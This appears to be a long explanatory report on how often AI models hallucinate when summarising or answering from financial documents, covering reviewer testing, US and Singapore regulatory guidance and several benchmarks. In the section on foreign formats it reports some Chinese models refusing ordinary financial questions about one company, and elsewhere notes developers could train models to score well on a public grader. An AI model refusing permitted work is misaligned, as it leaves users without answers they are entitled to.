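An organization can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. Suppose a bank plants 40 errors over a month, and the reviewers find 30 of them along with 12 real ones. Their catch rate is 75%, which suggests that there were about 16 real errors, four of which they missed. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Wolfe and colleagues also found, in a 2007 follow-up, that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert afterwards, when targets were rare.

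If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated catch rate will be too high. A bank should therefore plant superseded figures, figures from neighbouring columns and invented causes rather than absurd numbers. The software must record each planted error and block the document's release until it has removed them all.

### What supervisors require and advise

The rules for US financial firms apply to generated text mostly because they apply to everything a firm does. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its annual oversight report, states that this and other rules still apply when a firm uses generative AI. FINRA published the report on December 9, 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026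 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

The more specific points in that section are advice. FINRA lists steps that firms "may want to consider", including testing for accuracy, storing prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people review outputs and regularly check them for errors. It names hallucination as a risk but does not set an acceptable rate. The advice is directly relevant to summaries of filings, because FINRA's member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise text and extract information from it.

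US banks have even less formal guidance on generated text. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers testing, validation and monitoring, but a footnote excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores a borrower, but not a language model that summarises the same borrower's accounts. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management determines the controls for excluded tools.

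Even where the guidance applies, it is not binding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and was one of the three agencies, confirms in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk poorly.

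The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC (2026) suggests that a simple program with permission to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The agency used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

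Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two kinds of human control in the framework. A "human in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice can depend on the volume of work, the possible harm and whether the bank can reverse a mistake. Monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance, which is sensible when hallucinations are infrequent but serious. The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

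Banks still have a practical reason to prepare. The OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks detailed questions about AI governance and outside vendors in routine examinations, according to Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use.

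Singapore's guidance is broader. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and explicitly include generative AI. The provisions on oversight and risk management take effect a year later. MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching one is not an offence, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when assessing its risk. The draft called for human oversight and testing in proportion to the risk, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

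Banks in Singapore also have voluntary material. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two documents from March 2026: a MAS toolkit with case studies from financial institutions, and a handbook from the country's banking association on guardrails for generative AI.

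## Which model families hallucinate least on general tests

A model that makes fewer errors leaves less for detectors and reviewers to catch. Public tests rank model families differently, largely because they measure different abilities, so a family can do well on one test and badly on another. Some tests supply a document and check whether the model's output sticks to it, which is close to summarising a filing. Others supply only questions and check whether the model declines to answer when it lacks the information.

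### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara relaunched its leaderboard in November 2025 because the best models all had similar scores near the top of the old one. Each model now summarises 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara keeps the articles private, so developers can't easily train on them. The subjects include finance, stocks, business and law, and about half the articles are complex texts such as technical manuals.

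Every model gets the same prompt, with instructions to use only the passage, infer nothing and ignore its own knowledge. The prompt also includes a sentence for declining when the passage is unreadable or insufficient. Vectara's commercial HHEM classifier then grades each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries, excluding refusals, that it flags. Vectara left models that declined more than 5% of the articles off its top-25 list.

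Rates were much higher than on the old board, as Vectara had expected with longer and harder articles.

| Family | Models with low rates | Models with high rates |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.3% (the lowest) | Gemini 3 Pro, 13.6% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, close to the leader | R1, above 10% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, close to the leader | |
| IBM | Granite 4, close to the leader | |
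| OpenAI | | GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, above 10% |
| Anthropic | | Claude Sonnet 4.5, above 10% |
| xAI | | Grok 4, above 10% |

These results are a year old and include none of the current flagship models. Even so, they are a warning against choosing by family. A buyer who picked Gemini because it came first, but then used Gemini 3 Pro, would have had four times the winner's hallucination rate. With this many articles, chance moves a rate of 13.6% by less than one point in either direction, so the gap is not a sampling accident.

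Vectara published its results by subject only as a chart of selected models, without figures for finance. Hallucination rates differed consistently between subjects and generally rose with the length of the article. Annual reports are often several times longer than Vectara's longest articles, so a model may well do worse on a full 10-K than on Vectara's test.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

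Vectara describes all the models in the right-hand column as thinking models, meaning they can write out intermediate steps before answering. Small models did well, but size is probably not the explanation, because Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.2 are large.

DeepSeek offers the cleanest comparison because it made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed hallucination rates of 3.9% for V3 and 14.3% for R1 on its old set of articles. Such a gap could have several causes.

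One possible explanation is that reasoning models write longer summaries, which would raise the share of summaries containing a hallucination. If each claim were equally accurate and errors were independent, Gemini 3 Pro would have to make about 4.4 times as many claims per summary as Flash-Lite to turn a rate of 3.3% into 13.6%. That seems unlikely, since both models have the same length limit. The explanation fails for DeepSeek because R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, averaging 77 words against 88.

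Another possible explanation is that reasoning models add inferences. Developers train them to work out what follows from a text, but Vectara's prompt forbids them to include those inferences in a summary. Such a model might well connect the Leeds plant closure to Tarnbrook's restructuring costs. When Vectara examined the DeepSeek summaries in early 2025, it found that most of R1's unsupported statements were benign additions, such as true background facts, compared with a much smaller share of V3's. A bank that bans outside facts should still count these additions as errors, but R1's disadvantage would be smaller for a reader who minds only false statements.

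The grader may also treat the two kinds of model differently. When Vectara regraded the DeepSeek summaries using pairs of LLM judges and a method from Google, R1's rate fell to between 3% and 4.5%, and V3's to between 2% and 3%. R1 was still worse with every pair of judges, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of nearly four. Either HHEM exaggerates the difference or the LLM judges are too lenient about plausible additions. Grader error could explain the whole gap between the two Gemini models only if HHEM's false alarm rate were about ten percentage points higher on Gemini 3 Pro's summaries than on Flash-Lite's.

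A different grader and different documents produced almost the opposite pattern. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists these rates for models tested with FaithJudge, the grader that works from human-annotated examples:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 9.8% | Yes |
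| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | No |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.5% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | Optional |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% | No |

The three best models in this table are all reasoning models. Relying on a single leaderboard is especially misleading for o3-mini, which had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on Vectara's old board, among the lowest of any model, but 12.5% on FaithJudge. FaithJudge's documents include deliberately difficult articles, so the grader doesn't explain the whole difference. But o3-mini's low rate on the old board also shows that a reasoning model can score well under HHEM.

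The best explanation for the DeepSeek gap seems to be inferences the model adds, though the grader probably enlarges the gap. The effect of reasoning may also depend on the task. Reasoning helped in Nandula's test on filings, but finding and quoting a single figure leaves much less room for additions than writing a summary.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM, and its announcement of the new board ends by recommending HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations. High error rates for famous models help advertise both. Vectara also trains its own language models, including the one in its *How we fine-tuned Mockingbird V3 MM for semiconductor AI agents*. But it has no obvious reason to favour Google's cheapest model over Google's best one, so the conflict of interest casts more doubt on how high the rates are than on how the models rank. Another risk is that developers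 can download the open version of HHEM and train their models to score well on it.

### The Hong Kong ranking

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The University of Hong Kong's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), which ranks 37 models, does this for several families. It gives each model two scores from 0 to 100, one for controlling "factual" hallucination (false statements) and one for controlling "faithful" hallucination (departures from the instructions or supplied text). The final score is roughly the average of the two.

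| Model | Factual score, without and with reasoning | Faithful score, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68, 72 | 100, 100 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 64, 73 | 96, 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | 57, 60 | 88, 84 |
| Qwen 3 | 51, 55 | 76, 76 |

GPT-5's first figures are for its automatic mode, which reasons about some questions and not others.

Reasoning raised all four factual scores but none of the faithful scores, two of which fell by four points each. Those drops are weak evidence of harm because each may reflect a single test item. The faithful scores of the top 19 models are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test has only about 25 items.

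GPT-5 took the first two places, with 86 in reasoning mode and 84 in automatic mode. Claude 4 Opus followed with 83 and 80, then Grok 4 with 76. Gemini 2.5 Pro came ninth with 71. HKU Business School's announcement, *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, described the DeepSeek models as relatively weak.

Averaging the two scores makes the ranking less useful for choosing a summariser. OpenAI's o3 got a perfect faithful score but only 49 for factuality, the same as DeepSeek-V3, so it finished behind Grok 4 even though Grok 4's faithful score was 80. GPT-5's perfect score is also hard to reconcile with its hallucination rate of more than 10% on Vectara's board a few months later. A short test that most good models nearly pass can't detect errors that occur in one summary out of ten. All of these models are now out of date, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

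### FACTS Grounding

The Grounding part of Google DeepMind's FACTS suite comes closer to what a bank needs. Each task gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents come from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. LLM judges first reject responses that don't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the rest. The score is the share of responses that pass both checks.

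The first check in FACTS addresses a weakness of Vectara's leaderboard, where a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing very little. FACTS fails evasive answers, and because those failures include faithful but unhelpful responses, its score can't be converted into a hallucination rate.

Google DeepMind released the full suite, with a second version of Grounding, in December 2025. The launch scores were:

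| Model | Grounding | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 51.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 53.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro led the suite because it did best at remembering facts and at answering questions with a search engine. But it scored five points lower than the model it replaced at staying faithful to a document. Vectara's classifier also rated Gemini 3 Pro poorly, and two different graders are unlikely to share a bias, so the fall in faithfulness from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was probably real.

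Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on Grounding, a Google test, probably isn't due to judges favouring models from their own family. In the first version of the test, where a Gemini, a GPT and a Claude model each graded every response, that advantage averaged about three points. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by more than that, and averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect. FaithJudge, developed by people at Vectara and the University of Waterloo, also placed it near the top. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are only 0.6 points apart on Grounding, so judge bias could explain their order.

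### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the most widely quoted hallucination rate for questions that models answer without a source document. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures whether a model recalls facts and abstains when it can't. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas including business, law and health, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The models have no search or other tools. A GPT model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

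The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question that the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered incorrectly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. The benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

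Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the leaders on each measure, and the remaining figures in this table follow from the definitions.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most about 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% | At most 46 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the list and gives a wrong answer to about 22% of the questions. Its hallucination rate of 69% covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly, and means that it usually guesses when it lacks the right answer. Argon has a low hallucination rate, but its accuracy must be below roughly 48%, because a higher figure would have put it among the top three by net score. It gives no full answer to most of the questions it doesn't get right.

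The definition can make a model look worse when it improves. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If its developer then trains it to answer 30 of the declined questions correctly, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

A real example is less extreme. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore rose by less than two points, from 22.0% to 23.8%, even though the hallucination rate rose by nine. The net score did not change because the extra correct answers offset the extra wrong ones.

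Which of these models is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, as with Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon 59. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which puts Carbon ahead. With a nine-point penalty, Fable 5.1 would score about −130 and Carbon about 18, while Argon could reach 29 if its accuracy is close to its maximum. The models might score higher if the prompt stated the penalty.

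Overfitting to the published questions does not seem to be a problem. Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points.

For a bank, the more serious limitation of AA-Omniscience is that it tests models without documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on it, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Yet the same model was the best of the five on FACTS Grounding, was nearly the best in the FaithJudge results, and hardly ever hallucinated in Spörer's test on annual reports. Evidently, a model can hallucinate often when answering from memory and rarely when given a document. AA-Omniscience is more relevant when analysts ask a chatbot questions without attaching anything.

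Larger models also do not necessarily abstain more. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that accuracy on the test correlates closely with model size, but The Decoder reports that the hallucination rate does not follow size in the same way. Factual recall and the ability to detect gaps in it appear to be separate.

### How long a ranking lasts

The model family with the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience has changed repeatedly. When the test began in November 2025, Claude models had the three lowest rates (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3 Pro were among the highest, all at 88%. By April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 17%. By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models had the two lowest rates, and Cohere's Command A+ was third at 14%.

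The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the hallucination rate of Anthropic's models, by contrast, rose 14 points to 50% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain. Its net result still improved by seven points. Someone who chose Claude in 2025 for its tendency to abstain, and upgraded with each release, would have lost much of that advantage.

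The test changed during this period. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers, and in October it halved the number of questions, removing those that most models by then answered correctly. It warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions. These changes could explain small differences in scores, but they are unlikely to explain Google's fall from 88% to 4%.

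Rankings on tests that supply a document seem no more durable. Gemini 3 Pro was less faithful than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS, and DeepSeek's hallucination rate on Vectara's old board nearly quadrupled from V3 to R1. A trait can persist through several releases, as with the three identical Gemini rates, but a developer can also change it abruptly by training a model to reason or to abstain. A family's name is therefore a poor substitute for testing the exact version and reasoning setting a bank intends to use.

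The hallucination rates that developers publish with new models can change within a day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The first copy listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About three hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, which increased the reported improvement from threefold to almost fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance, and it kept changing the hallucination figure afterwards.

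## Which model families hallucinate least on financial and other high-stakes documents

Two benchmarks from 2026 test models on financial material, and different families hallucinated least on each. On Financial Touchstone, where models answer short questions from passages of annual reports, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hallucinated least. On AgenticFinBench, where models do their own research and write long answers, OpenAI's models hallucinated least by a wide margin.

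### Short answers from annual reports

For the Financial Touchstone benchmark, Spörer gave 20 models the same five passages for each question, so the search for passages can't explain differences between their scores. Six questions cover each company's key financial metrics, cash flows, revenue, revenue growth, business segments and legal form. An LLM judge compares each response with a human-written reference answer. A response on key metrics passes if it includes at least 60% of the metrics in the reference answer, including all the headline ones. A response on segments must list every major segment.

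Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, at 88.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86.7%. The table shows other models from both ends of the ranking. All scores exclude the 575 questions for which the search missed necessary information.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.13% | 83.5% |
| Grok 4 | 4.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 69.2% |
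| Grok 4.1 | 5.2% | 80.9% |
| Magistral (Mistral) | 9.2% | 70.1% |
| Mistral 3 | 13.0% | 81.3% |
| Human annotators | 2.8% | 82.8% |

Hallucination and accuracy are only loosely related. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked thirteenth for accuracy, while Mistral 3 ranked fifth despite hallucinating more than any other model. Kimi K2.6 had the best combination of the two, with the second-lowest hallucination rate and the third-highest accuracy.

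The gap between Gemini and Kimi is meaningless. Spörer describes the hallucination rate as a share of claims, but the published percentages fit a share of answers. If they are shares of answers, Gemini hallucinated in two answers out of 2,392 and Kimi in three. Including the questions with poor search results raises the counts to five for Gemini and four for Kimi.

Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 1.7%, about twenty times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also did worse than its predecessor on FACTS Grounding, so the decline in faithfulness appears on financial documents too. Mistral's results are another reason not to choose a model by its family, because Mistral Large was close to the top of Vectara's leaderboard.

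#### The judge and the scoring

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model and also the judge for 16 of the 20 models. If its judgments were biased towards its own family by about three points, as in the first version of FACTS Grounding, that would account for Sonnet's lead over Kimi and more than half of Opus's.

A newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the other four models: Kimi K2.6, Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.7 and ERNIE 5.1. Those four had the second- to fifth-lowest hallucination rates, from 0.13% to 0.88%. They may be faithful models, but a more lenient judge would produce the same pattern. Spörer had independent judges regrade 100 answers and found 89% to 94% agreement, which is reassuring about accuracy, but a sample of 100 contains too few hallucinations to show whether the two judges were equally strict about them.

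The rates are also low because Spörer's judge doesn't count a real figure with the wrong year or label as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave wrong or incomplete answers to about 560 questions it had enough information to answer, but the judge recorded only two hallucinations. Some of those 560 answers probably contained mislabelled figures, which would count as hallucinations in a summary.

The comparison with people favors the models, because the human annotators had to find the right pages themselves, while the models' scores exclude every question on which the search failed. With those questions included, Claude Opus 4.6 would score about 74%, below the human 82.8%. But the annotators had no deadline and were told to double-check everything, so Spörer regards their score as the best that analysts are likely to achieve.

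Some reference answers are also debatable. Only two models passed a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021. The reference answer lists five areas in which the company hoped to grow, such as skin care and plant-based foods. Most models were marked wrong for giving Unilever's three formal reporting segments instead, though an accountant would probably have given the same answer.

#### Foreign formats and refusals

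Hallucinations were most common on Indian reports. Six models, including both Claude models and GPT-5.2, invented a growth rate for the lender Bajaj Finance, and only two of the 20 models gave the correct rate. Another question required reading revenue in crores, an Indian unit of ten million. GLM 5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 answered it correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not. Spörer suggests that Chinese models may have seen more Asian financial documents in training. Two questions are weak evidence for that, but a bank with Asian clients should test models on Asian filings.

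Chinese models sometimes refused ordinary financial questions. Three DeepSeek models declined the same five questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Moonshot's API rejected 20 questions sent to Kimi K2.6, but the model answered all 20 through another company's service. Refusals made up less than 0.1% of the Chinese models' responses, so they barely affect the ranking, but they could leave a bank without answers about particular companies.

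The ranking includes no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model and no Claude model later than 4.6. The labels "DeepSeek V3.1" and "DeepSeek V3.2" are also uncertain, because Spörer ran both through the same undated API name and could not confirm which version had answered.

### Research answers by agents

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues at NashNova Research, 2026) covers newer models and more open-ended work. It uses 230 requests that people had sent to financial AI agents, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English. Some ask for a single fact, but about two-thirds call for analysis or investment research, such as valuing a company. The benchmark has no reference answers because many of the requests have several defensible ones.

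The researchers tested 18 configurations, each combining a model, a harness and a level of reasoning effort. They kept a trace of each run, which records what the model's searches and other tools returned. A DeepSeek model split each response into atomic claims, and another audited them. The auditor first checked whether the trace supported the claim, then whether the claim was true, searching for more evidence where necessary. The audit produces four outcomes.

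| Outcome | Supported by the trace | Result of the factual check | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970, as some online reading notes stated |
| True but ungrounded | No | Confirmed | The cost of capital includes both interest and the return that shareholders demand |
| Unverified | No | Neither confirmed nor refuted | Core property assets yield 5% to 5.5% |
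| Hallucinated | No | Refuted | Pop Mart's shares had risen 16.6% that year, when they had fallen about 17% |

A claim therefore counts as hallucinated only if it is both false and unfaithful to the source. The inflation figure is false, since the book that the notes describe gives about 2.5%, but it does not count as hallucinated because the model copied the error from its source. The true headcount at the Leeds plant would not count as hallucinated either, even though Tarnbrook's release does not give it. An auditor who wants every statement traced to a document needs a stricter rule.

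The table shows results for some of the configurations. The last column counts responses with at least one hallucinated or unverified claim.

| Model and harness | Claims per response | Claims hallucinated | Responses with a hallucination | Responses with an unconfirmed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 46 | 0.09% | 3.0% | 26.5% |
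| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 56 | 0.20% | 10.9% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini CLI | 85 | 0.23% | 12.6% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 56 | 0.40% | 16.5% | 48.7% |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's own | 73 | 0.45% | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 41.7% | 66.5% |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 39 | 2.38% | 41.7% | 90.0% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49 | 2.13% | 47.0% | 88.7% |

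OpenAI's lead is large and does not depend on short answers. GPT-6 Astra made two hallucinated claims in 230 responses, and its hallucination rate per claim was about one-eighth of Gemini 4 Argon's. The lead also holds outside OpenAI's own program, Codex CLI. On Pi, GPT-5.6 Sol hallucinated in 2.6% of responses, compared with 10.9% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The order of Claude, Gemini and Kimi is less certain. Chance could explain the difference between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, and Gemini falls behind both Claude and Kimi when unverified claims are counted. Nearly 70% of Gemini's responses contained something the auditor could not confirm, partly because the responses were long.

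Kimi's longer responses were also more likely to contain an unconfirmed claim. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the responses into four groups by number of claims, the share with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most. The share of individual claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% across the groups.

The two highest claim-level rates, for DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro, are somewhat unfair because the researchers had only partial traces for them. The auditor often couldn't see what their tools had returned, so it would count a false claim copied from an unseen source as a hallucination instead of as grounded. But that probably explains only part of the high rates. In configurations with complete traces, at most 47 false claims counted as grounded, while Seed-2.1-pro had about 240 hallucinated claims.

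#### How reliable the audit is

Senior financial experts agreed with about 92% of the auditor's verdicts at each stage, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. An 8% error rate could easily distort a measured hallucination rate below 1%, but false alarms seem to be rare. The auditor refuted only two of about 1,190 ungrounded claims by GPT-6 Astra. Missed errors are a bigger concern, because the auditor refutes a claim only when it finds evidence that directly contradicts the claim. The true hallucination rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the measured ones.

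The auditor does not seem to have favoured its own family, since DeepSeek configurations had some of the highest rates. The comparison still isn't entirely even, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and most of the others ran at high.

The audit changed which configuration ranked first. Before it, the researchers scored responses only against a list of points that a good answer should cover and mistakes it should avoid, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi came first. Deductions for factual errors then lowered its score by 7.6 points out of 100 and dropped it to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI lost 0.3 points and rose from fifth to first. A bank that judges answers by how thorough they look could choose a model that hallucinates in two answers out of five.

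Harder requests led to more hallucinations. Averaged over all 18 configurations, 12.2% of responses to simple lookups contained a hallucination, compared with 19.6% of responses to the most complex research requests. The models answered easier questions from memory more often than harder ones. About 36% of the claims in answers at the two easier levels were true but ungrounded, compared with 13% to 16% at the two harder levels.

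### Whether the model or the harness matters more

Three of the models ran on the same three harnesses, so the effect of the model can be separated from the effect of the harness. Each cell below gives the share of claims that were true but ungrounded, followed by the share of responses with a hallucination.

| Model | Codex CLI | Pi | DSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.2%, 3.0% | 15.5%, 2.6% | 35.0%, 7.4% |
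| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.3%, 13.5% | 12.2%, 10.9% | 46.9%, 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3%, 13.0% | 1.5%, 41.7% | 17.3%, 31.3% |

For each question, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of true but ungrounded claims in each of the nine responses and subtracted the average for that question. The harness accounted for 28.6% of the sum of the squared differences, and the model for 8.8%. The rest came from particular combinations of model, harness and question, and from chance.

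Hallucination depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of harness. Averaged across harnesses, the share of responses containing a false claim was about 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Averaged across models, it was about 10% for Codex CLI, 18% for Pi and 20% for DSH. The choice of harness mattered more for grounding, which is whether the true claims had evidence behind them.

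This is probably because a harness influences how much the model looks up, while the model determines how accurate its unsupported claims are. GPT-5.6 Sol's unsupported claims were almost always true. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi rarely made unsupported claims, but 29.5% of those the auditor could settle were false.

"Harness" here includes the prompt as well as the software. On Pi, DeepSeek had instructions to search when needed and cite its sources, while on DSH it had only the default instructions. Part of the harness effect may therefore come from the prompt, which a bank can change without replacing anything else.

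In all 18 configurations, responses had a larger share of grounded claims when the model had consulted financial data. After adjustment for configuration and type of request, the difference was 26 percentage points, but it fell to 8 points among responses in which the model had retrieved some evidence. Most of the benefit may therefore come from retrieving any evidence, not financial data in particular. Retrieving data also did not guarantee a correct answer. Kimi K3 had two sources that implied Pop Mart's shares had fallen, but it wrote that they had risen.

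### Summaries of filings and earnings calls

Neither benchmark tests how well models summarize a user-supplied document. Financial Touchstone's answers are mostly short lists of figures, and only 17 of AgenticFinBench's 230 requests are mainly about interpreting company results or guidance. A model that copies a revenue figure correctly may still invent a cause or drop a qualifier when it summarizes an earnings call.

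Another benchmark, Finance Agent, includes newer models but also reports no hallucination rate. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first on November 19, 2026, with 69.5% accuracy on tasks typical of a financial analyst. Gemini 4 Neon scored 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%. Financial Touchstone's results show that accuracy can be a poor guide to a model's hallucination rate.

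*Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Claude 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Cohere model summarised long financial reports. GPT-3.5 and the Cohere model could not do the task in any meaningful way, and Claude 2 handled the long reports better than GPT-4. The paper also classified the types of numerical errors in the summaries and found that better prompts improved GPT-4's use of numbers only a little. All these models are now obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

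A more recent experiment, described in *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026), tested whether a summary changes an investment decision. Researchers from several countries, including some at JP Morgan, BlackRock and State Street, took documents from the 100 largest US stocks for the first three quarters of 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models reduced the management discussion in each quarterly report to its 20 most important points. Gemini 3.1 Flash then recommended buying, holding or selling the stock, once from the summary and once from the full text. The researchers repeated this with earnings call transcripts.

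If a summary preserves what matters, Gemini should make the same recommendation from the summary as from the full text. But it also gave different recommendations when given the same full text twice, in about 11% of cases for management discussions and 9% for earnings calls, so only changes above those rates can be attributed to the summaries.

Unlike a faithfulness score, this design can detect a summary that misleads by omission. If a model left out the fall in Tarnbrook's operating income, every sentence in its summary could be faithful and the recommendation could still change from "hold" to "buy". But a reader can't tell from a changed recommendation whether the summary contained a false statement, left something out or merely sounded more optimistic.

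### Medical summaries and the severity of errors

Medical researchers have done more to measure the harm a faulty summary could do. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes from 18 experimental configurations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinated, and 44% of those hallucinations were significant, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45%.

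A significant hallucination therefore appeared in about 0.65% of sentences. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have an 18% chance of containing at least one. The rate is an average over all 18 configurations, so it doesn't describe any single system, and it can't be used to compare current models.

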